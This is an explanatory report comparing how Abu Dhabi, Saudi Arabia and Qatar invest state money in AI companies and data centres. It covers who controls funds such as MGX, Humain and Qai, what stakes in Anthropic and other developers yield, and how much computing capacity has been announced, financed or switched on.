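# Gulf AI investment: Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and Qatar compared

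## The investors and companies of the three states, and who controls them

Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are Gulf oil and gas producers that are putting public money into artificial intelligence (AI). They buy shares in AI companies, most of them American, and build data centres at home and abroad. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are sovereign states. Abu Dhabi is the largest of the seven emirates that make up the United Arab Emirates (UAE), holds most of the federation's oil and runs its own investments. Much of the money comes from sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. *QIA Wants a Bigger Role at Home* (Domat, 2026) puts spending by Middle Eastern sovereign investors at $102 billion across 245 deals by September 2026, with only a fifth of it at home.

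An AI chip, or GPU, is a processor that trains and runs AI models, usually from the American firms Nvidia or AMD. Compute is the processing capacity that these chips supply in a data centre. Builders state a data centre's size in electrical power, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), with 1 GW equal to 1,000 MW. Some count only the IT load, which is the power that reaches the computers, and leave out cooling and other overheads. A government may want its territory to be a capital hub, where AI companies seek money from local investors, or a compute hub, where outside customers have their models trained or run.

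The three states' oldest motive for investing in AI is to secure an income after oil and gas. Gulf News' *Aramco to acquire minority stake in PIF’s AI company HUMAIN* places the company within Vision 2030, Saudi Arabia's plan to diversify its economy, and *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions*, from Qatar's Government Communications Office, gives the same reason. The US-Israeli war on Iran has made this more urgent. Iranian strikes knocked out 17% of Qatar's capacity to produce liquefied natural gas, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz paralysed exports. Domat puts the state's oil and gas revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at about $240 million, down from $9.3 billion a year earlier. All three states can also cheaply generate the large amounts of electricity that data centres use. Investing in American companies gives Gulf governments something to bargain with in Washington,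 which controls access to the leading AI chips. These are American designs, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, decides which foreign buyers need a licence. In May 2025 an email, now on file in the US register of foreign agents, passed on PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) to a recipient who was preparing for President Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia that week.

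Controlling a fund or company involves appointing its chair, supplying its money, and deciding whether to sell it or its holdings. Different people may do each of these. A minority investor, for example, may supply a great deal of money without being able to appoint the chair or sell the company or its holdings.

### Abu Dhabi

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan heads most of Abu Dhabi's AI bodies. He is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to Dina's *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (2026). Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026), which covers the October board meeting he chaired at MGX, the emirate's AI investment firm, also identifies him as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. He also chairs the AI company G42, the conglomerate IHC and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest sovereign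 fund. According to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026), he is also responsible for the UAE's strategic ties with the United States. Some of the companies he heads depend on US chip rules.

Mubadala is a sovereign fund of about $385 billion owned by the Abu Dhabi government. Its chair is Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, another of the president's brothers. AI is one of many sectors it invests in.

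G42 is an operating company that builds and runs data centres, sells cloud services and develops AI models. Its backers include Mubadala and Microsoft, which bought a minority stake in 2024. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports preliminary talks between G42 and US companies over the sale of a majority stake, which could move control of the company out of Abu Dhabi.

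Mubadala and G42 are the founding partners of MGX, which is barely two years old and invests in AI developers, chips and data centres. An ordinary sovereign fund invests the state's money and answers to the state, but MGX manages outside investors' money as well as Abu Dhabi's. Nagraj (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* that its $49 billion Fund I attracted institutional and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Dina says these include pension funds and the sovereign funds of neighbouring states. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* gives MGX's target as more than $100 billion in assets.

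In a private equity firm, outside investors pledge money, the manager calls for it as it finds deals, and the manager's own backers invest alongside. The outsiders normally pay a fee and a share of the profits, and they have no vote on what the fund buys or sells. A Canadian or Korean pension fund, for example, could pay for part of a purchase that a board in Abu Dhabi had chosen. In return, the manager usually has to sell within about ten years and hand back the proceeds, whereas a sovereign fund can hold a share for fifty years.

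International Holding Company (IHC) is harder to classify. It is a conglomerate listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange, so its money is not formally state wealth. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both IHC and Royal Group, a private business group that owned most of IHC's shares for years. In September 2026 IHC confirmed that its ultimate parent is now an entity called Fount Trust. *IHC confirms Fount Trust as ultimate parent after ownership restructure* (Essaid, 2026) reports that IHC said its beneficial ownership (who ultimately profits) had not changed, but did not identify the beneficial owner.

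IHC often appears in lists of Abu Dhabi's AI investors, but its own AI spending looks small. Its chair links it to the emirate's AI effort more than its spending does. Real estate and construction support its revenue, according to *Abu Dhabi's IHC more than doubles net profit in first nine months* (Cabral, 2026). In June 2026 the company planned to invest up to $8 billion within six months, and *Abu Dhabi’s IHC announces first tranche of Dh5bn share buyback programme* (Rahman, 2026) lists the sectors as mining, energy and financial services. IHC's clearest AI investment is through its subsidiary Alpha Dhabi, which committed $1 billion to AI companies in October through a fund called Alpha Wave III, according to *Alpha Dhabi commits $1bn for global AI investments* (Khan, 2026). The fund's manager draws on such a commitment over time, so Alpha Dhabi may still hold part of the money. The full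 $1 billion is an eighth of the $8 billion IHC planned to invest, and about a fiftieth of MGX's fund.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has gathered its AI business into one company, Humain. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), a sovereign fund of about $900 billion chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, founded it in May 2025. Humain builds data centres, sells computing and cloud services, develops AI models (including ALLaM, an Arabic language model) and makes applications for industry and government. PIF soon added to Humain the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, an older company that PIF owned outright, according to an October 2025 Aramco press release. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has since signed partnerships with Nvidia, Amazon's cloud division and Elon Musk's xAI, among others.

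The same press release covered a planned purchase by Aramco, the Saudi national oil company, of a "significant minority stake" in Humain. The two sides had then agreed only a term sheet, which still needed final contracts and regulators' approval. PIF and Aramco announced the deal's completion on 1 November 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). Aramco now holds 49% through a subsidiary, and PIF keeps 51%. According to the full statement, which appears in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026), Aramco is contributing 9.9 billion riyals (about $2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. The statement gives no value for these assets, so Humain's valuation cannot be calculated from the cash figure alone.

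Aramco's cash goes into Humain rather than to PIF as the seller, so it can pay for construction. It is still state money in a broad sense, because the Saudi government owns the great majority of Aramco. The deal therefore adds a second state-controlled funder alongside PIF. PIF, which the crown prince chairs, can outvote Aramco.

PIF wants others to help pay for Humain partly because the kingdom is reining in public spending. The fund has been explicit that its companies "must reduce their draw on the sovereign", in the words of Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal, quoted by Hancock. Data centres suit a fund in that position poorly because most of the cost comes before customers pay anything. If Humain raises money elsewhere, PIF can keep its own or spend it on its other companies. Hancock also cites a report that Humain is seeking global and local investors for a $2.5 billion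 fund to build data centres. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates thinks outside investors are also a way to gain access to American chips.

Amin told a Riyadh conference in October 2025 that he aimed to list Humain on stock exchanges in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and in 2026 he announced that he was assembling a team to prepare for it. Davis says a listing would give Humain capital that investors cannot ask to have back, audited accounts, and a public record that makes borrowing cheaper. He also sees a difficulty with the timing, because in 2029 Humain would be in the middle of its building programme, with most of the spending still ahead.

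A listing could also end PIF's majority in Humain, since it holds only 51%. If Humain issued new shares and PIF bought none, an issue equal to 2% of the existing shares would reduce PIF's stake to exactly half (51 shares out of 102), and a larger one would take it below half. If the public ended up with a fifth of the company, PIF would hold about 41% and Aramco about 39%. The state would still control Humain through the two together, but PIF could no longer be sure of outvoting all the other shareholders on its own.

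### Qatar

The Qatari state owns the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which owns the national AI company, Qai. QIA describes its task as safeguarding the well-being of future generations through long-term investment, and it began in 2005 with a charter centred on investing abroad. It does not publish comprehensive data on its holdings, according to Reuters' *Qatar sets up wealth fund division for domestic investments* (2026), so the usual figure for its size, $580 billion, is an estimate by the research firm Global SWF. QIA's chairman is the central bank governor, Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed bin Saoud Al-Thani, according to Middle East AI News' *Brookfield, Qai form $20B AI infrastructure venture*, and its chief executive is Mohammed Saif Al-Sowaidi.

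Qai launched on 8 December 2025, according to the state news agency, QNA (2025). The government's announcement describes it as a QIA subsidiary that will "develop, operate and invest in AI infrastructure", in Qatar and elsewhere, and sell access to computing. Its chairman is Abdulla Al Misnad. The day after the launch, QIA's *Newsroom* reported a partnership between Qai and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. The partners plan to invest $20 billion, which they have not yet spent.

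In September 2026 the government regrouped QIA's domestic holdings. A new division, Doha Investment, took charge of 45 state-owned companies that make up roughly a third of QIA's assets, or about $190 billion by Global SWF's estimate. *Qatar Investment Authority consolidates domestic portfolio* (Sergie, 2026) lists Qatar Airways, the bank QNB and Qai among them. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, chairs the division, and the commerce minister, Sheikh Faisal bin Thani Al Thani, is its managing director. Sheikh Faisal told Reuters that officials had considered the consolidation for more than a decade. QIA still owns Qai, but a cabinet minister now manages the portfolio it belongs to.

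The supply of money is the weak point. QIA grew by investing surplus gas revenue, and there is now hardly any. In April the finance minister said that Qatar could manage for six months without drawing on its reserves, and that period has passed. The government still has a stabilisation fund, central bank reserves and room to borrow, and Domat notes that a withdrawal from QIA would be the first ever. QIA has also kept investing, putting in $10.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But if the government did begin to withdraw money from the fund, Qai would be competing with the state budget for it.

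The main bodies compare as follows in December 2026.

| Body | Owner | Head | Source of money | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi government | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed (chair) | State wealth | Sovereign fund across many industries |
| G42 | Shareholders including Mubadala and Microsoft | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed (chair) | Shareholders and customers | Data centres, cloud services, AI models |
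| MGX | Founding partners Mubadala and G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed (chair) | Abu Dhabi backers and outside investors | Investment in AI companies, chips and data centres |
| IHC | Fount Trust as ultimate parent, with other shareholders; beneficial owner undisclosed | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed (chair), Syed Shueb (chief executive) | Its businesses and shareholders | Conglomerate, with little in AI |
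| PIF | Saudi state | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman (chair) | State wealth | Sovereign fund, majority owner of Humain |
| Humain | PIF 51%, Aramco 49% | Tareq Amin (chief executive) | PIF and Aramco; outside investors and a listing planned | Data centres, cloud services, AI models |
| QIA | State of Qatar | Sheikh Bandar Al-Thani (chair), Mohammed Saif Al-Sowaidi (chief executive) | Past gas surpluses | Sovereign fund, mostly abroad |
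| Qai | QIA, through Doha Investment | Abdulla Al Misnad (chair) | QIA, with Brookfield as partner | AI infrastructure and computing services |

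## What the Gulf owns in AI companies, and what ownership gives it

Reports of Gulf money in AI mix commitments, which are promises of money, with investments, which are money paid for shares, and with the current value of those shares. An unrealised gain is the rise in value of shares that the investor has not sold. MGX's $49 billion fund is the total that its backers committed, $4 billion above its target. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX had already used the fund to invest in 14 companies when it closed. The backers still hold any money that MGX has not yet called for.

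Adding up funding announcements can count the same money twice. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, raised $65 billion in May 2026, but Quartz (2026) notes that $15 billion of this came from investments that large cloud companies had already promised.

In September 2026 Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), the emirate's international financial centre, reported more than $100 billion in AI-focused capital. This is Abu Dhabi's largest claim about AI money, but it is hard to tell how much has been invested. *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* (Dina, 2026) points out that ADGM's press release describes the sum in one place as deployed from the centre, which means already invested, and in another as held by entities established there, which may mean not yet invested. About half of the total is MGX's fund, and neither description fits it well because part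 of that money is probably still with MGX's backers. ADGM also counted an agreement on AI reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

The $100 billion also reflects where investors are registered, which may be far from where they spend. A fund in ADGM can buy shares in a San Francisco company without building anything in Abu Dhabi. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that AI investors now use Abu Dhabi as a legal base, but weak evidence of how much the emirate has bought.

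Private AI companies raise money in rounds, in which investors buy new shares on common terms. The lead investor usually negotiates the price. Leads and co-leads tend to take large portions, and the other participants accept the terms on offer. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). MGX was one of five co-leads. QIA took part without leading (TechBriefly, 2026).

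Three months later, MGX and QIA joined Anthropic's $65 billion Series H round as ordinary participants. Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the round. Windows Report's *Anthropic Hits $965 Billion Valuation After Massive $65 Billion Series H Funding* lists MGX below a further group of co-leads, and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA took part.

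### The holdings compared

The amounts in this table are for whole rounds, of which the Gulf investor supplied only a part.

| Investor | Company | Investments |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | Anthropic | Co-led the $30 billion round, joined the $65 billion round, bought more at the November 2026 listing |
| MGX | OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT | Co-led a $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment |
| MGX | xAI and SpaceX | Joined xAI's $20 billion round; also invested in SpaceX, of which xAI is now part |
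| MGX | Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications with their own data | Joined a $5 billion round at a $190 billion valuation |
| MGX | Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug discovery company | Joined rounds of $2.1 billion and $5 billion |
| QIA | Anthropic | Joined the $30 billion and $65 billion rounds |
| QIA | SambaNova, an AI chip start-up | Joined rounds in February and July 2026, the second for $1 billion |
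| Humain | xAI | Invested before xAI became part of SpaceX |

MGX has the broadest holdings and has backed Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which compete directly with one another. This makes sense for an investor that expects AI developers as a group to become very valuable but does not know which will win. But a company has less reason to share its plans with a shareholder that also owns part of its rivals.

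The Anthropic rounds show how much an early investor could gain. Suppose a fund put $1 billion into the February round. The $380 billion valuation included the $30 billion raised, so the fund would have bought 1/380 of the company, or about 0.26%. The May valuation of $965 billion also included the $65 billion raised in that round (Anthropic, 2026), so the shares that existed before it were worth $900 billion. The fund's stake would then have been worth 900 ÷ 380, or about $2.37 billion.

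Dividing 965 by 380 would give $2.54 billion, which is too high because it counts cash that other investors had just paid in as part of the fund's gain. The new shares also reduced the fund's stake in the company to about 0.25%. Any shares Anthropic issued between the two rounds, for instance to staff, would further reduce both the stake's value and its percentage.

Until November these were values on paper that few shareholders could turn into cash. A private valuation applies the price of the newest shares to every share, including the many that nobody has offered for sale. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in an initial public offering (IPO), selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares closed that day at $97.17. At that price MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion, its spokesperson told Bloomberg News. MGX had added to its holding in the IPO, and the spokesperson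 said buying over several rounds had kept its average price attractive.

A day later the shares closed at $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), a fall of 8.5%. The fall applied to the full value of MGX's holding, including the amount MGX had paid, so its gain shrank by at least $1.7 billion in one day, although its position in the company had not changed.

MGX's gain also gives a rough idea of the size of its stake. At the first day's close, Anthropic was worth just under $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares that staff and others have a right to receive, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). MGX's holding was worth $20 billion more than it cost. If it had cost $10 billion, about a fifth of MGX's fund, it would have been worth $30 billion, or roughly 1.7% of Anthropic. That would be a small minority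 stake, but enough to make MGX one of the company's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic partners, as 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026) describes it.

QIA has invested in fewer of these companies, but its investment in SambaNova gained value faster than Anthropic did. SambaNova sells chips and systems for inference, the stage at which a trained model answers users. Its valuation rose from $2 billion in the February round to $11 billion in the July round, according to Gulf Times' *QIA participates in SambaNova's $1bn Series E funding round* (2026). If the $11 billion includes the $1 billion of new money, the earlier shares became about five times as valuable. But SambaNova is much smaller than Anthropic, so QIA, a $580 billion fund, would need to own a large part of it for the gain to matter.

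Saudi Arabia's plan is the most different of the three. Humain, which has invested in xAI, also plans to start a $10 billion global AI venture capital fund, which it first outlined in 2025. Amin, its chief executive, said in 2026 that the fund might be larger and might launch by the end of that year. Hancock reports that the fund will invest only in companies that agree to run some of their computing in Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," Amin said. Humain is also setting up a vehicle called Humain Limitless for AI companies in Saudi Arabia.

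Such conditions would give Humain influence that a small shareholding does not, because a company would have to accept them before receiving any money. They may also narrow Humain's choice of companies. A developer that many investors want to fund can take money elsewhere without conditions, while a young company with few offers may agree to move some of its computing. Humain could therefore end up with the companies that most need its money, which are not always the best investments. A company could also satisfy the condition by opening an office in Riyadh instead of moving its computing, in which case Humain's data centres would gain no customer.

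### Whether a stake buys influence

In June 2026 The Intercept, an American investigative news site, criticised Anthropic for taking Abu Dhabi's money. A month earlier, Anthropic had argued in a policy paper that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. The policy paper discussed China at length but did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of Anthropic. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, considers this a double standard because he regards Abu Dhabi as a repressive and authoritarian monarchy.

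The charge of inconsistency stands whether or not MGX has ever asked Anthropic for anything. The UAE's absence from the paper is harder to use as evidence of influence. Washington treats the UAE as a partner, so a paper about competition between the United States and China might have left it out anyway. A company may also avoid criticising its investors to keep them happy, without being asked. That self-censorship would still be a form of influence, but outsiders would find it very difficult to detect.

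Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described a more specific danger in a staff memo that WIRED published in July 2025. He wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf, although this would probably enrich dictators, because staying at the front of the field would be much harder without the region's capital. He wanted the investors' role to be purely financial, but he thought the implicit promise of money in later rounds could give them some soft power and make their other requests harder to resist.

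On this argument, an investor's influence comes from the money a company still hopes to raise from it. Money already paid gives the investor little to threaten with, since the company need not return it, but a company that expects to ask for more has a reason to stay on good terms. Anthropic's spending plans are large enough to make this plausible. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that its October 2026 IPO filing showed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more.

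The same filing weakens the argument, though. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and an accompanying private share sale. That would bring its cash to about $248 billion, before any spending since the filing. This would not cover all the commitments, but they fall due over many years, and customers' payments will meet part of them. Anthropic can also now sell shares to anyone on the stock market. Amodei's worry was reasonable for a private company in 2025, but it applies much less to a listed company with this much cash.

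OpenAI is a better candidate. It was still preparing for a possible listing when MGX's board reviewed its investments in October, and it has repeatedly raised money from MGX. But MGX is only one of OpenAI's many funders. The four rounds in which MGX backed Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI raised $237 billion in total. MGX's entire fund, which has also had to pay for its other holdings, equals about a fifth of that.

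Neither MGX nor QIA had its own seat on Anthropic's board before the IPO. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the board's seven seats. Ordinary shareholders had elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no financial interest in the company, could choose four directors and had left one of those seats vacant. Investors who held voting preferred shares together chose only one director, Yasmin Razavi.

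The IPO gave outside shareholders even less say. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, a single special share carries 50.1% of the votes. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company they own. Holders of the class A shares that the public can buy divide the other 49.9%, so a fund with 2% of those shares would cast about 1% of the votes, and the founders could outvote it. Anthropic warns class A holders in the filing that they generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

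*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an exception. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share of the vote follows the split among the class A holders. The class A holders would then decide the result, and the fund with 2% of those shares would have 2% of the effective vote, so it would still need many allies.

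Shareholders can have influence without votes. Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders, Amazon with 14.6% and Google with 13.4%, hold only non-voting shares, but they have leverage because they supply its computing capacity and sell its products. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses all the capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the big cloud companies' marketplaces, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these partners might put their other customers first.

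Unlike Amazon and Google, a Gulf fund that supplies only money has no hard-to-replace service to withhold from an AI company. It could sell its shares, but a holding of one or two percent would find other buyers, and selling would lower the value of the shares it kept. Its large unrealised gain also gives it a reason to protect the company's reputation and prospects. The case of Amazon and Google suggests that a Gulf state would gain more influence as a supplier that an AI company could not easily replace, which is closer to what Humain wants from its venture fund.

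Gulf investors may still benefit from their stakes, even without influence over decisions. Investors in a private company often learn about its finances and plans before the public does, and a fund that has backed a developer several times will find it easier to arrange a meeting about a data centre. These advantages are modest, and GIC and dozens of American investors have them too.

### MGX and QIA in the same rounds

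MGX and QIA bought into both of Anthropic's 2026 private rounds, but this did little to make them rivals as shareholders. Neither could have gained control by outbidding the other. Both profit when the share price rises, and a new investment by one at a higher price raises the value of the other's existing stake. They can compete for a place in an oversubscribed round or for the standing of a co-lead. Of the two, only MGX co-led the February round, and neither had a leading role in the May round.

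MGX's and QIA's interests are more likely to diverge when they sell. MGX will eventually have to return its outside investors' money. QIA has no such deadline, but the Qatari government may need cash from it. QIA's Anthropic shares are now easier to sell than most of its domestic companies, so they could be among the first assets it sells if the government asks. A large sale by either fund could lower the price for the other, although both have small stakes compared with Amazon and Google.

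The two states compete more directly over where an AI company puts its data centres and offices after they invest than over its shares, because many funds can own shares in Anthropic at once but each site can be in only one place. Humain's planned fund would make that competition part of the investment, since a start-up that accepted its terms would have less computing work or fewer jobs to offer Abu Dhabi or Doha.

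## How much computing capacity each state has announced, financed and switched on

Gulf companies announce data centres years before any of the computers are running, and headlines tend to give the final size. Projects can be sorted into four stages. A project is announced when its backers have made it public, perhaps with a preliminary agreement or a call for bids, but can still drop it cheaply. It is contracted once someone has signed a binding order for building work, chips or computing services, and financed once lenders or shareholders have committed money specifically to it. It is operating when installed chips are doing work for users. The order can vary, because a company with plenty of cash may start building before arranging loans.

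Companies sometimes state computing capacity in megawatts and sometimes in chips. Humain equates 84 MW with about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kW per chip, in its October 2026 plan with Nvidia (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). That power has to supply the chip and the memory, networking and other equipment around it. At the same rate, 25 MW would run about 8,000 chips, 200 MW about 64,000 and 1.9 GW about 610,000.

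Newer chips need more power each. The plan's first phase has 14 MW for about 6,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or 2.3 kW each, and its second has 70 MW for about 21,000 of the later Vera Rubin chips, or 3.3 kW each. At those rates, a 1.9 GW programme would hold about 810,000 Blackwell chips but only 570,000 Vera Rubin chips. The Vera Rubin chips would still do more computing in total because each is much faster, so chip counts are a poor way to compare projects from different years.

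### Saudi Arabia

Humain started in May 2025 with three American partnerships. Nvidia announced that Humain planned up to 500 MW of AI data centres over five years, beginning with a supercomputer of 18,000 Blackwell chips. AMD announced that it and Humain would spend up to $10 billion on another 500 MW over five years. Amazon Web Services announced that it and Humain would put more than $5 billion into an "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 Humain outlined a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States. At 3.1 kW each, the full 600,000 would need almost 1.9 GW.

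The October 2026 plan is much smaller, at 84 MW. Seventeen months after the launch, Humain was preparing to install its 6,000 Blackwell chips from the last quarter of 2026. The Vera Rubin phase should follow between June and August 2027, but it still depends on final agreements. An unnamed American customer would take 50 MW of that phase and Humain's own cloud service the other 20 MW, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain has not said whether the 84 MW counts towards its earlier targets. If it does, it is about a sixth of the 500 MW that Nvidia announced.

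The other two partnerships are harder to measure. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported in August that AWS also had a Saudi cloud project ready to launch by the end of the year. This may be Amazon's general cloud service for the kingdom, which would need far fewer AI chips than the zone it planned with Humain.

Humain's longer-term targets are inconsistent. Hancock gives 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, while Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) gives 3 GW by 2030. The 1.1 GW difference between the 2030 figures is more than double the combined capacity of all Saudi data centres in early 2026, which was 467 MW, according to official data, up from 68 MW in 2021. That total includes ordinary cloud and company computing, so the kingdom's AI capacity must be lower.

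Humain's most advanced large site is at Oxagon, an industrial city in the Neom development on the Red Sea coast. Humain and the developer DataVolt plan 360 MW there, and construction has begun. The first phases should open from the last quarter of 2027. In October 2026 Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). That is half of the initial 100 MW, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Nebius rents computing to others, so it will have to find customers for whatever capacity it takes.

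xAI could be a much larger customer. It and Humain, which later invested in it, announced a Saudi data centre of about 500 MW in November 2025. But xAI's parent, SpaceX, now earns a growing income from leasing out computing capacity, as Varghese reports. A company with capacity to lease is a less certain tenant than one that is short of it.

In Riyadh, Humain is seeking a builder for a 100 MW data centre that it could later expand to 200 MW. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the engineering, procurement and construction contract at $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. Such contracts usually leave out the AI chips, which cost more than the building.

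In November 2026, the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend up to $667 million, the first loans tied to specific Humain equipment. The loans pay for about 8,000 chips, which will use about 25 MW, and for substations and grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW, 40 times as much. Building the grid capacity first makes sense because a substation takes years to build and lasts for decades, while a chip bought too early loses value in storage.

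The loans follow a January framework of up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW. That is at most $4.8 million per megawatt, less than half the estimated construction cost in Riyadh, so Humain will need other money even for those 250 MW. Its planned $2.5 billion data-centre fund is one possible source, but the fund was still looking for investors in September.

### Abu Dhabi

The UAE and the United States announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit in May 2025. G42 is building it and will operate it with American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) states that the computing capacity is reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. Abu Dhabi would provide the land and power but have limited say over who uses the chips.

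The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank as G42's partners. Construction began in 2025, and The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost at $30 billion. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first 200 MW would start before the end of 2026. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described it as expected, and the campus had nothing running at that point. G42 and Amazon already operate other data centres in the country.

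If Abu Dhabi's 200 MW opens on time, it will provide more than twice the capacity of Humain's whole Nvidia expansion and will open several months earlier. The 200 MW is only 4% of the 5 GW Abu Dhabi has announced.

At Stargate UAE's price of $30 million per megawatt, 1.9 GW would cost Humain roughly $57 billion. Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash, the $667 million of loans and the $2.5 billion fund, if Humain raises it, add up to about a tenth of that. Data-centre companies rarely need all the money in advance, since banks will lend against a long contract with a reliable customer. Firm contracts with companies like Nebius can therefore help Humain borrow for construction as well as bring in revenue.

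### Qatar

Qatar's headline figure is the $20 billion announced for a December 2025 venture between Brookfield and Qai. QIA's *Brookfield and Qai Form $20 Billion Strategic Investment Partnership for AI Infrastructure* and Brookfield both confirm the venture. The partners intend to build an "Integrated Compute Center" that would sell computing to the region. Brookfield's plan to open an office in Doha, which La República's *Brookfield abrirá una oficina en Doha para ampliar su fuerte presencia* (2026) reported in October, is a sign of commitment but adds no computing capacity.

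In October 2026 Qai was installing its first chips in an existing MEEZA data centre so that it could start serving businesses quickly. Qai's chief operating officer thanked MEEZA, a Qatari IT company, for making room for "the most advanced chipset compatible with the data centre infrastructure", according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). The wording suggests that the building limited which chips Qai could install. The newest AI systems use so much power per rack that older data centres often cannot supply or cool them.

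Qatar is building on a small scale. In September MEEZA awarded a contract worth more than 500 million riyals (about $137 million) for a new data centre, according to a company announcement in Gulf Times (2026). At Riyadh's cost of $10 million per megawatt, that would buy roughly 14 MW. Another company, Syntys, broke ground on a 20 MW site in November, according to MEED's *Syntys breaks ground on 20MW Qatar data centre* (2026). On 2 December MEEZA announced that a global cloud company would lease 3.6 MW from it for 444 million riyals (about $122 million), according to Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal*. The leased capacity would support about 1,200 AI chips if the customer used all of it for them.

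### Capacity at home and abroad

Gulf investors also own or plan data centres in other countries. The largest is Aligned Data Centers, an American company that MGX and its partners have bought. They valued it at about $40 billion when they announced the deal in October 2025, and its sites in the United States and Latin America then had more than 5 GW of operating and planned capacity. The new owners have committed another $5 billion to expand it. In France, MGX, the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral plan a campus of up to 3 GW.

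On paper, MGX has a share in more capacity abroad than G42 plans to build at home, but owning these sites does little to make Abu Dhabi a compute hub. Aligned's tenants run their work under American or Latin American law and have no reason to deal with Abu Dhabi. Mistral will have priority on the French campus. MGX earns a return from both, while the host countries collect taxes and can regulate who uses the computers.

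Foreign sites have the advantage of being out of range of Iranian missiles, and their owners can buy American chips for a data centre in the United States without an export licence. Investing abroad has also helped the UAE secure capacity at home, because it agreed to put money into Stargate's American data centres as part of the deal that gave it access to Nvidia's chips.

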